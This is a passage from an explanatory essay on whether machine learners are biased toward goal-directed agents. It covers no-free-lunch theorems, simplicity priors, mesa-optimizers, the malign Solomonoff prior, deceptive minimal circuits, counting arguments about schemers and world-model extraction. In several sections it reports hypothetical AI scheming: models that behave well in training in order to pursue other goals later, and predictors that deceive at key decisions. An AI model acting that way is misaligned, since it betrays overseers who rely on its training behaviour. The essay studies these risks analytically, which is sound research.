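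A good track record does not exempt an algorithm from the theorem either. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each design an algorithm for any problem they are given. Smith's algorithms have done better on most past problems. One forecaster predicts that they will keep doing better, and another predicts that Jones's will do better from now on. Averaged uniformly over possible universes, the two forecasters are equally accurate. Similarly, a lamp-following learner's success in a thousand earlier corridors supports using it in the next one only if we assume that corridors tend to resemble one another. Wolpert's earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, makes the general claim that anyone who fits a function to data and relies on it in the real world is assuming something about the physical universe.

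### Replies to the uniform average

Most people are willing to make such an assumption. Wolpert calls the uniform average a tool for proving results about other distributions, and he does not recommend it as a description of the world. But he has also argued that anyone who uses a particular learner must either show that the true distribution favours it or admit that they have no formal justification for choosing it.

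Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this demand in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. They endorse an earlier observation that a uniform distribution over targets describes a universe in which learning is impossible, because no number of examples changes the odds for the next input. They argue that Wolpert must justify that distribution before calling all learners equivalent, and that he has not done so. They still accept that any learner that works from data alone does badly on some problem where another learner does well, a weaker conclusion that needs no distribution over targets. In the corridor, when the true rule is "always go right", a lamp-following learner gets only 6 of the 16 untrained combinations right, while a learner that always goes right gets all 16.

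Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform distribution with the Solomonoff prior, which favours structure. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million ones has a very short program, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly needs one about a million bits long. Under the Solomonoff prior, a string's weight roughly halves with each extra bit in its shortest program. Orseau and colleagues considered a similar weighting for device descriptions. Lattimore and Hutter call this bias universal because it favours no class of structured problems over another.

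They then prove that a free lunch exists under this prior. Suppose the inputs are all *n*-bit strings, the answers are 0 or 1, and the training set contains all but a fixed number *k* of the inputs. For large enough *n*, some learner has an expected error below 1/2.

The proof uses a learner that answers 1 for the remaining inputs whenever every training answer is 1. The rule "always 1" keeps a fixed share of the prior however large *n* becomes. The other rules that give 1 throughout training, but 0 on some remaining input, are limited in number, and the weight of each shrinks toward zero. When the training answers are mixed, the learner can avoid doing worse than chance on average, so it beats chance overall by a small amount.

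Lattimore and Hutter describe this result as "extremely weak". If 1 stands for "right", the learner in their proof would produce "always go right" in the corridor. Their choice of a constant rule is not evidence that a universal bias disfavours goals, since they needed only one simple rule and a constant is the easiest to work with.

They also present an algorithm that does well on all structured problems, but only if it receives good training data, and they prove that choosing the training inputs at random helps. They think even the best algorithm is unlikely to perform well without good data. The corridor's training data are poor because the four combinations weren't chosen at random. If they had been drawn at random from the 20, there would have been only a 4% chance of the lamp being to the walker's right in all four, and "always go right" would usually have failed in training if the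 true rule was to follow the lamp.

Wolpert replies that this work shows learners differ under a particular assumed distribution, which is consistent with his theorem. That leaves the question of whether real data follow that distribution.

### Evidence that real data are simple

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that it is true, and that neural networks share the preference for simplicity. They begin with a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. A classifier that predicts labels well also provides a way to compress them, because we can store the classifier and then use few bits for each label it expected. Random labels cannot be compressed, so a classifier can do better than guessing on them only to the extent that the classifier itself is long. For *n* random labels from *C* classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier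 *p* satisfies

cross-entropy(*p*) ≥ ln *C* − (ln 2 ÷ *n*) × (K(*p*) + 2 log₂ K(*p*) + log(1/δ) + *c*).

Cross-entropy measures how badly the classifier's probabilities fit the labels, and uniform guessing gives a cross-entropy of ln *C*. K(*p*) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the classifier, and *c* is a constant that depends on the programming language. With a million random labels from two classes, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can lower cross-entropy by only about 1% compared with uniform guessing.

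Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and of most of the data tables they tried. The labels compressed enough to reject the idea that they were random. They also turned rows of tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per column. A small convolutional network, designed for photographs, still learned to classify these images well. They then combined the network's training error, its compressed size and the number of examples into an upper limit on its error on new rows, and this limit accounted for most of the network's accuracy.

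They next tested language models on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave sequences an average probability that fell exponentially with the length of their shortest formula. Larger versions of the model gave simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller versions did. GPT-3 had already learned from a huge body of text, so this preference for simple sequences may come from the text as well as from the learner.

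A test on GPT-2, an earlier model in the same series, rules out that explanation. Goldblum and colleagues had untrained copies of the model, each with new random weights, generate binary sequences of ten symbols. Sequences that repeat a short pattern, such as all zeros, appeared exponentially more often than sequences without one. Training on text made the preference stronger. The result for random weights comes from the architecture and the initial weights, but it does not show which solution training would reach when several fit the data. The sequences also involve no actions or goals, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about agency.

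### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that learning relies on any general fact about the universe. They describe many standard learners as taking two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules chosen for the problem at hand. The model expresses the bias, and we can ask whether the learner uses it well.

Empirical risk minimization, for example, picks the candidate with the fewest training errors. If the training and test inputs come independently from the same source, its expected error satisfies

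expected error ≤ error of the best candidate + √(ln *N* ÷ 2*n*),

where *N* is the number of candidates and *n* the number of examples. Suppose the corridor supplies 100 examples at random from all 20 combinations, and the candidates are "toward the lamp" and "always go right". The expected error is then at most 6 percentage points above that of the better candidate. With all 2²⁰ functions as candidates, the formula allows a gap of 26 points. A perverse learner that picks the candidate with the most training errors has a matching guarantee of ending up close to the worst candidate, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald see a clear reason to prefer the ordinary one.

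This does not contradict Wolpert's theorem. When there are very many possible inputs and every target is equally likely, each candidate in a fixed model is wrong about half the time. The best and worst candidates then have nearly the same error, so it makes little difference which one a learner approaches.

In the original corridor, where all four examples have the lamp in cell 5, the guarantee covers only new cases that also have the lamp in cell 5. Both candidates are perfect on those cases. They also tie on the training data, so this learner's bias for or against lamp-following depends entirely on how it breaks the tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's description of the method allows any tie-breaking rule, and the guarantee places no condition on the choice.

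The tie-break matters far more in neural networks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that a large network can represent almost any continuous function, so we learn little about its bias from the set of candidates. Billions of settings of the weights may fit the training data perfectly, and stochastic gradient descent tends to reach particular ones, such as those whose weights can be stored at low precision without losing accuracy. They conclude that deep learning has no crisp separation between the learning algorithm and the inductive bias. We therefore can't tell whether a network favours agentic solutions by listing what it can represent.

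### From simplicity to agency

These replies do not show that neural networks favour agents. The argument that they do is that real problems tend to have simple rules, neural networks favour simple rules, and a goal can summarize a great deal of behaviour in a few words. But it also needs the premise that, among the solutions that fit the data, the agentic ones are simpler than their rivals by the measure of simplicity that the learner's bias follows. Neither Lattimore and Hutter's theorem nor Goldblum and colleagues' experiments show this.

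Suppose that in some programming language "always go right" is three bits shorter than "toward the lamp". If the true rule is drawn from these two with weights that halve for each extra bit, the odds are 8 to 1 against lamp-following, and *q* is 1/9. A learner that picks the shorter rule goes right everywhere and gets about 14.9 out of 16 answers correct on average, against 7.1 for the lamp-follower. Its simplicity bias suits this world well and is a bias away from lamp-following. In a language with a short command for the direction from walker to lamp, "toward the lamp" could be the shorter rule, and these results would reverse. Kolmogorov complexity does not determine which language to use, because it is defined only up to a constant that depends on the language, and that constant may be much larger than three bits.

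The same dependence appears in actual learners. In the single-unit networks described earlier, a fixed subtraction step was enough to change which of the two rules the unit learned.

Developers might also create a bias toward agency indirectly, by keeping the designs that perform best. If the correct rule in their tasks was often goal-directed, but the examples didn't determine which rule was correct, the designs they kept would tend to favour goal-directed rules. But this argument depends on how common such tasks are, much as the corridor example depends on *q*, and we can't infer that from the general simplicity of real data.

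Program length may also be a poor guide to how simple an algorithm is for a network. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the architecture behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, do limited computation for each input, so they can't carry out many algorithms that have short programs. A planner that simulates thousands of moves may take only a few lines of code and still need more steps than the network can perform.

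## Arguments from simplicity, speed and counting

A planner can be a short program even if it takes a long time to run. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used this fact in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* to argue that ordinary training might produce planners without anyone intending it.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on a goal represented inside the system. If training produces such a network, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". The criterion depends on how a system works internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search. In the corridor example, the mechanism that simulates each move meets the criterion, but the table and the comparison don't.

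### The argument from compression

The argument from simplicity has three premises: some tasks require complicated behaviour, learners tend to select solutions with short descriptions, and a search procedure has a short description because it works out each response when needed instead of storing them all. If these premises hold, a learner that faces a task that requires complicated behaviour will tend to select a search procedure.

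Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that has to output a path through a maze. Suppose training contains a single maze whose correct path has 5,000 steps. With four possible directions, each step takes 2 bits to store, so the whole path takes 10,000 bits. If a general path-finding program takes 2,000 bits, a learner that selects the shortest program will choose it over the stored path, even though both fit the training data equally well. The learner will then be able to solve other mazes too.

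They also argue that varied environments favour search. Suppose training can supply *P* bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, and that the model will face *N* situations that each need a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits on tuning responses, which it must divide among the *N* situations, or on building a search procedure, which can work on whichever situation arises. If the procedure contributes *x* bits at run time and costs *f*(*x*) bits to build, each situation receives

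(*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x*.

Suppose that building each bit of run-time search uses 10 bits that could otherwise go to tuning the policy for each situation. With five situations, each loses 2 bits of tuning and gains only 1 bit from search, so search is a net loss. With 100 situations, each loses a tenth of a bit and still gains 1, so search is a net gain. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. The assumption that every situation needs its own policy fails in the corridor, for example, where one short rule covers all 20 combinations.

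The argument about variety is also mostly about the data, since a varied training set can rule out solutions that don't search. The single maze is a better example of inductive bias because both solutions fit the data.

### What each solution costs

A table for a corridor with *n* cells has a one-bit entry, "left" or "right", for every ordered pair of different positions, so it takes *n*(*n* − 1) bits. Suppose that a planner, a program that simulates both moves and picks the better one, takes 200 bits whatever the length of the corridor. The table is shorter than the planner for corridors of up to 14 cells, since it takes 182 bits at 14 cells and 210 at 15.

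This comparison leaves out the rule "go right if the lamp's number is larger". If that rule takes 40 bits, it is shorter than the table in corridors of seven or more cells, and shorter than the planner in corridors of any length. A learner whose preference halves with each extra bit would favour this rule over the planner by 2¹⁶⁰ to 1. If the lamp is always at the right-hand end during training, "always go right" also fits the training data and is probably even shorter.

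The compression argument therefore shows that a simplicity bias favours short procedures over long tables, but many short procedures involve no planning. The bias favours a planner only when no shorter heuristic can do the task. Hubinger and colleagues accept this for tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly with a few simple rules. They contrast it with chess and Go, where the best programs of the time combined learned heuristics with a hand-coded tree search.

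Even mazes don't always require search. If all the walls connect to the outer wall, a walker that keeps one hand on a wall will eventually reach the exit, and a very short program can implement this rule. The rule can fail when the maze contains loops, because the walker may circle a detached block of wall forever. It also wastes steps in dead ends. The case for search is much stronger when the task is to find the shortest path through many different mazes with loops, because no short rule of this kind is known to work for all of them.

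### Charging for time and choosing a language

Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of a program and ignores how long it runs. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a cost that includes running time:

Levin cost = minimum over programs of (length in bits + log₂ of the number of steps).

Doubling the running time adds only one bit. A penalty proportional to the number of steps is much harsher. The figures below use invented running times for three ways of computing "toward the lamp" in a 15-cell corridor.

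| Mechanism | Length | Steps | Length + log₂ steps | Length + steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 210 | 20 | 214.3 | 230 |
| Planner | 200 | 1,000 | 210.0 | 1,200 |
| Comparison | 40 | 10 | 43.3 | 50 |

The planner still scores better than the table under Levin's measure, but much worse when each step counts as much as a bit of length. With that penalty, it would score better than the table only in corridors of 35 cells or more. A planner that looks 20 moves ahead, with two options at each move, has about a million sequences to consider. This adds about 20 bits under Levin's measure and more than a million under the harsher penalty.

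Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on time to disfavour them, because a time penalty rewards a learner for working out useful heuristics during training. They add that memory can weaken the effect of the time penalty, since a recurrent network, which passes information from one step to the next, can spread a long computation over many steps, while a network without memory has to finish its computation before each output.

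Program length also depends on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites the standard theorem that limits the difference between two languages to a constant, the length of an interpreter for one written in the other. That constant can be large enough to change which mechanism is shortest. In a language with a single command for "choose the action whose result scores best", the 200-bit planner might take 20 bits and be shorter than the comparison. Whether neural networks behave as though they had such a command is an empirical question.

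### Goal-seekers in the shortest programs

Paul Christiano argued that a pure preference for short programs would favour goal-seekers even for a task with no actions, such as predicting a sequence. Mark Xu (2020) developed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The Solomonoff prior gives weight to every program that outputs the data so far, and more weight to shorter ones.

A program can be short because it simulates a universe with simple laws and reads its output from one location there. In a universe that runs for long enough, intelligent beings might evolve. They might work out that someone elsewhere uses the prior to make decisions, and take control of what the program reads. They could then supply accurate predictions until an important decision came up, and at that point supply a false one that served their own ends. If the whole program is shorter than one that predicts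 the data without this manipulation, the prior gives the false prediction more weight than the true one.

Nobody has proved that such programs would dominate. The argument needs the simulated universe, the location of the output and the beings' choice of target to take fewer bits in total than the honest description, and no one has calculated these lengths. The blogger nostalgebraist also points out, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so beings inside a program cannot compute it either, or simulate anyone who uses it exactly.

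Cole Wyeth, who had been sceptical, wrote in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that he had come to take the argument more seriously, though he still has many reservations. The prior does not account for whoever computes the predictions being part of the world they are predicting, and Wyeth thinks this might let the simulated beings influence the predictions. A reader replied that any real machine would have to use an approximation of the prior, to which the argument may not apply.

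The beings could also deceive only a limited number of times. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that when the true sequence is binary and follows a computable rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Each false prediction eliminates the programs that made it. But the bound doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen, and a few well-timed ones could be enough for the beings' purposes.

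The argument is about an ideal predictor with unlimited computation. A neural network that does a fixed amount of work per input cannot simulate a universe until life evolves in it, so the argument gives little reason to expect goal-seekers in trained networks, even if it holds for the Solomonoff prior.

### The smallest circuit

Christiano suspected that the problem would disappear if we selected for efficient computation instead of short programs. In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), he asks about Boolean circuits, which are logic gates wired together without loops. A program can repeat one instruction a thousand times, but a circuit needs a separate copy of the gates for each repetition, so its size reflects both stored information and running time.

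Christiano uses "daemon" to mean a goal-seeker that solves the task because doing so serves some other goal. He asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. Intuitively it could not, because a daemon uses some of its gates to decide whether to predict well, and replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" would give a smaller circuit that does the task equally well.

The circuit for the corridor can be simplified in a similar way. A circuit that simulates each move needs gates to calculate the two new positions, calculate their distances from the lamp and compare those distances. A smaller circuit can just compare the two original positions.

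Christiano could not turn the intuition into a proof, and he had no precise definition of a daemon. The most natural proof would also give a method for converting any daemon into a smaller circuit, but no efficient method can do this if strong enough cryptography scrambles the daemon's workings. Hubinger and colleagues proposed a broader conjecture, that the smallest circuit for a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. The conjecture would rule out even planners whose goal was the task itself.

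Evan Hubinger then argued against relying on small circuits for safety, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He proved a conditional result:

1. Assume a collection of tasks for which the smallest adequate circuit first searches for a good policy and then runs it. The tasks might be to classify images after seeing different sets of examples, for instance.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a policy that behaves deceptively.
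3. Combine the tasks into one large task that begins in a randomly chosen member of the collection and stays there.
4. A circuit performs well enough on the large task exactly when it performs well enough on average across the collection. The smallest circuit is therefore the same in both cases, and it is deceptive on the large task.

A commenter on Hubinger's post observed that the proof doesn't depend on what "deceptive" means. It works for any property of a circuit, and it doesn't require the circuit to perform search. It shows that a question about a collection of tasks can be restated as a question about one task. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it and said he had included the story about search to make the assumptions plausible.

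The dispute is therefore about the assumptions. A critic in the same discussion asked why the smallest circuit would search for a policy when it could have a good one built in. Hubinger replied that building in the answers takes too large a circuit when there are enough tasks. For example, a circuit that finds the lowest point of any of a huge number of bowl-shaped functions should be smaller if it uses a general method such as gradient descent than if it stores a list of solutions. The critic agreed about lists but still expected specialized heuristics to beat general search. If Hubinger's first assumption is true, the conjecture he and his colleagues made a few months earlier is false, since a smallest circuit that searches for a policy is a mesa-optimizer. Neither the assumption nor the conjecture has been proved or disproved.

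### Counting schemers and counting overfitters

Counting arguments compare the number of possible solutions of each kind. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considers "schemers", models that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. A model that values good behavior for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. On the strict version of the argument, this means that more of the possible models that score well in training are schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which we should take the possibility seriously because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer.

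*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) replies that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. It gives the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10 to the power 430,096,561 functions fit the training data. The share of these functions that gets even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard software to calculate. If training picked one of them at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but real networks succeed.

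Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. The researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training could have produced the same functions, but it reached 98.5%.

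Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. The probability of rolling a six is 1/6 if we treat a die's six faces as equally likely, but 1/2 if we treat "six" and "not six" as equally likely.

Their parallel refutes the claim that training is equally likely to produce any function that fits the data, but it doesn't show that networks are biased against goal-seeking. In the addition example, we know which function generalizes correctly, but in the corridor example, "toward the lamp" and "always go right" are both regular ways to extend the data. A general bias toward regular functions therefore gives no reason to expect one over the other.

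### Counting again with different units

Several defenders of counting arguments replied that we should count programs or weight settings instead of functions. Suppose a computer has 200 bits of program memory and ignores anything after the last instruction. The 40-bit comparison leaves 160 bits free, so 2¹⁶⁰ memory contents implement it, while only one implements a planner that needs all 200 bits. Counting memory contents thus gives the same odds as halving a program's weight for each extra bit. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* uses this connection to define the Solomonoff prior by the probability of drawing a program at random.

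Simple functions outnumber complicated ones when counted this way, so the argument no longer predicts that networks fail to generalize. One defender, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, argues that it still predicts schemers, because a program that contains "the goal is" and then uses whatever bits come next in memory is shorter than one that also specifies a particular goal. Most memory contents would then give the program an arbitrary goal.

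This requires almost every goal to produce good behaviour in training, which would be true only of a model that already understood its training and planned around it. The defender accepts that counting arguments are evidence against networks having such abilities, but assumes that future systems will have them. The argument is therefore about which goals a capable planner would have. It can't support a bias toward planners, because planning is one of its premises.

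A critic in the same discussion asked what counting adds once simplicity determines the weights. Suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can be confident that the probability of heads is near 0.6, because the guesses aren't equally plausible. Another participant answered that under every reasonable measure he could think of, most goals would still differ from the ones people want. The online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the related claim that an AI might pursue something it wasn't trained to pursue "because there are many ways to perform well in training".

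The corridor is small enough that we can count in several ways. If we count functions, 65,536 fit the four examples, and one of them is "toward the lamp".

To count goals, suppose the model is a competent planner with one of four goals: reaching the left end, reaching the right end, approaching the lamp or avoiding it. Only reaching the right end and approaching the lamp fit the training data, so if we weight the goals equally, approaching the lamp has a probability of 1/2. But if we list "the right end", "cell 5" and "the highest-numbered cell" as separate goals, that probability falls to 1/4, even though the possible behaviours are the same.

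If *a*, *b* and *c* in the single unit from the first section can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 weight settings, and 11 fit the examples. Eight of these always go right, two go toward the lamp, and one goes right unless the lamp is in cell 1. With the fixed subtraction step, the unit has only two weights and nine settings. Three fit the examples, and two of those go toward the lamp.

| What we count | Candidates that fit | Share that go toward the lamp |
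|---|---|---|
| Functions | 65,536 | 1/65,536 |
| Goals of a planner, four listed | 2 | 1/2 |
| Weight settings, plain unit | 11 | 2/11 |
| Weight settings, unit with subtraction | 3 | 2/3 |

Starting from zero weights, gradient descent always turned the plain unit into "always go right" and the unit with subtraction into a lamp-follower, so none of these shares matches what training produces. Counting weight settings still correctly predicts the direction of the difference between the two units, because it takes the architecture into account. Researchers can sample larger networks at random to measure how well such counts predict the results of training them.

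### A separate store for goals

Counting goals makes the most sense if a network keeps its goal in one place and its methods for reaching goals in another. Carlsmith calls this a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-achieving engine", where changing the slot's contents redirects the whole system. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce this separation, because an engine that can serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one and can't use shortcuts that work only for that goal. They note that training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts.

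For much the same reason, the comparison needed less machinery than the planner in the corridor. The balance could change if a network had to pursue many goals, for example because each input named a different object to find. One shared engine would then need less machinery than a separate heuristic for every object, but it still need not plan. The comparison could read its target's position from a slot and still just compare two numbers.

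Belrose and Pope also argue that a system's explicit internal goal may be a poor guide to its behaviour. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough proposals, the system would probably pick plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They see no reason for it to pick a plan such as blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. The system searches and has an explicit objective, so it is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' criterion, but it might score low on a behavioural test for the goal of avoiding lawsuits. A system with a better classifier could behave differently.

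Belrose and Pope go further and say that goals are only a way of describing patterns in behaviour. One reader who praised their overfitting parallel rejected this claim as "greedy reductionism". The objection to goal slots doesn't depend on this claim, since a network could have real internal goals without keeping them in a separate, replaceable store.

### Deep learning as a search for short programs

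These arguments all depend on what counts as simple for a trained network. In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), Zach Furman proposes that deep learning works because it is a practical way to search for simple programs built from reusable parts. Furman says the idea is widespread among researchers but rarely written down in full.

One of his main examples is a small network that learned to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing their sum by 113). It first memorized the fraction of possible pairs it was trained on and did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs quickly rose to almost perfect. Researchers examined its weights and found that it represented numbers as positions on a circle and added them by combining angles.

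A full table of the answers has 12,769 entries and takes about 87,000 bits, so a general method can save a lot of space. Both solutions fit the training pairs. Furman attributes the switch between them to weight decay, a form of regularization that keeps shrinking the weights. The example supports the premise that a learner can favour a compact procedure over stored answers, but not the step from compact procedures to planning, because the circular method considers no actions and has no goal.

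Furman acknowledges that such cases don't establish a consistent bias toward simplicity. He also points out that we have no definition of the program a network has learned. The program has to be a mechanism rather than a function, but weights vary continuously, so we could gradually change a table into the circular method without crossing any obvious boundary. Until we have a definition, the length of a network's program has no exact meaning, and neither does a claim that the network learned the shortest one.

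He proposes replacing length with degeneracy, meaning that some changes to the weights leave the output the same. If a unit never activates, for example, the weights leading out of it can take any value. A solution with many such free directions occupies more of the space of possible weights, much as a short program leaves more of a computer's memory free. Gradient descent may also get stuck there, since moving in those directions doesn't change the error. On this view, a planner's simplicity depends on how many weight settings implement it in a given architecture rather than on how many lines of code it would take.

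Training can also fail to find a simple solution. In the discussion of his essay, Furman gives the example of pseudorandom functions, which have short programs but produce outputs that look random to anyone without the key. No training method that runs in a reasonable time can learn them from examples, because it could then break the corresponding codes. A reader describes a less extreme case, in which a network had to combine the answers to several simple image problems into a single yes or no. The network stopped learning at about four problems when its only feedback was on the final answer, but could handle up to 20 when it also got feedback on each problem.

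The same obstacle might keep gradient descent from finding a planner. Hubinger and colleagues note that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can miss an excellent solution if everything nearby performs badly. A planner has to both predict the results of its actions and compare them, and neither ability helps without the other. If most of a planner has to be in place before it reduces the training error, gradient descent may settle on a longer heuristic that helps from the start.

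## Same behaviour, different mechanism

If gradient descent misses a planner and settles on a heuristic, the resulting network may still make every move the planner would have made. Knowing which functions a learner prefers therefore doesn't tell us which mechanisms it prefers. The probability of a function is a sum:

P(function) = Σ P(mechanism), over every mechanism that computes the function.

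Suppose a learner can reach only four mechanisms in the corridor. All four fit the training examples, so the examples do not change their probabilities. The figures below are invented.

| Mechanism | Function | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Toward the lamp | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Comparison | Toward the lamp | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Simulation | Toward the lamp | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Fixed output | Always go right | 0.1 | 0.1 |

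Both learners produce lamp-followers with probability 0.9, so by a behavioural criterion neither is biased relative to the other. But A produces a planner with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.7. The odds of a planner are therefore 1 to 9 for A and 7 to 3 for B, so by a criterion that requires planning, B has a bias of 4.4 bits relative to A.

A planner whose goal is the right-hand end would also go right every time. If we add that mechanism to the list, a learner with the same prior over functions could give planning any probability from 0 to 1.

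### When the mechanism matters

The lamp-following mechanisms stop being interchangeable when something changes. A sixth cell, as we saw, defeats only the table.

Suppose instead that the goal is for the walker to stand two cells from the lamp. The simulation needs one new step, which picks the move whose predicted distance is closest to 2. With the walker in cell 3 and the lamp in cell 4, the simulation predicts a distance of 2 after "left" and 0 after "right", so the walker goes left. The table needs eight new entries, one for each combination in which the lamp is next to the walker. The comparison only determines which side the lamp is on, so it needs a way to measure distance.

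Damage also affects the mechanisms differently. Reversing one table entry changes one move in 20, while reversing the comparison changes all 20. Suppose the simulation is damaged so that it wrongly predicts that "right" leaves the walker in place. All 20 moves remain correct, because staying in place still ranks above moving away from a lamp on the right and below moving toward a lamp on the left.

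Further training can also make the mechanisms behave differently. Suppose the walker is trained to avoid the lamp, using new examples in which the lamp is always on its right. A table can fit these examples by changing ten entries, and the walker will still approach lamps on its left. A network built around a single comparison can fit them by reversing that comparison, and the walker will then avoid lamps on both sides.

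### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

If the situations are varied enough, perhaps only planners can succeed in all of them. The agent structure problem is the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Agent-like behaviour means steering the world toward particular outcomes in many different environments. Agent-like structure usually means a model of the world, a procedure that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of which results are better.

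One objection is that a lookup table can copy any agent for a fixed number of steps without having this structure. One reply is to limit the length of the system's description. If each observation is a single bit, a table that covers every history of up to 30 observations has about two billion entries, and each further observation doubles that number. A suitable limit would exclude the table but allow a planner. Another reply is to require success in environments that the table does not cover.

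Both replies rule out the table, but like the argument from compression, they still allow short heuristics such as the comparison. To rule those out too, the environments would have to be so varied that no short heuristic does well in all of them, and it is hard to say what kind of variety is enough.

Another reply is that a table that acts like an agent is very unlikely to arise by chance, so an agent-like process probably produced it. The Sphex wasp, for example, repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, but we could say that natural selection did the searching that led to the routine. This reply doesn't show that a trained network is more than a table, because we could count gradient descent, which searches for weights that reduce the training error, as the agent-like process.

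Agent structure may also be hard to recognize. A system could consider one possible version of the world at a time, adjusting its plan slightly to suit each one. Its plan might end up close to what a planner with a full world model would choose, but we would never find such a model in its memory.

Researchers who tried to formalize the problem in 2024 wanted to prove, roughly, that if a system has a short enough description, runs for long enough and performs close enough to the ideal, it must have at least a certain degree of agent structure. They had not yet defined that degree, so they had no exact conjecture to prove or refute.

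### Recovering a world model from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about one part of this structure. The agent in the theorem receives a goal and the history so far, and always takes the same action when both are the same. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach cell 2, then cell 5", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

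The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can observe the state fully, and that it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states must stay fixed. For every goal of depth up to *n*, where *n* is greater than 1, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then estimate the probability *P* that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

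√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 1/2, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is optimal for goals of depth 51. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises to 0.14.

In the proof, we offer the agent choices between goals. Suppose the corridor has a slippery floor and "right" succeeds with probability 0.8. We ask the walker to try "right" ten times from cell 3, returning after each attempt, and let it choose between two goals: at most *r* successes, or more than *r*. An optimal agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. At *r* = 7 it picks "more than 7", which has probability 0.68, and at *r* = 8 it picks "at most 8", which has probability 0.62. We can infer from this switch that "right" succeeds with probability between about 0.74 and 0.84. Longer series of attempts narrow the range.

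Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot observe everything and proves that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model.

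Depth is essential to the result. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only has to reach its goals immediately after its first action, we can't learn anything about the transition probabilities from its policy, even if that policy is optimal. The damaged simulation in the corridor shows how an agent can act perfectly on immediate results while predicting them wrongly, because an agent that looks one step ahead only needs to know which result is better.

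An agent can have a world model in this sense without being a planner, because the extraction procedure uses only the policy. If a giant table and a planner gave the same action for every goal and history, the procedure would extract the same model from both. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model for planning. The theorem therefore limits which functions a very general agent can compute, but it does not show how likely each mechanism for computing them is. It also does not establish a learner's bias when the training data are as narrow as the four corridor examples, since "always go right" fits those data without any general ability.

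According to Richens and colleagues, an older result called the good regulator theorem proves only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy must be deterministic. The policy is then interpreted as a model of the system, so even a policy that takes the same action in every state, such as always going right in a corridor, would qualify. This is much weaker than the claim sometimes drawn from the theorem, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

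### Two ways to add numbers on a circle

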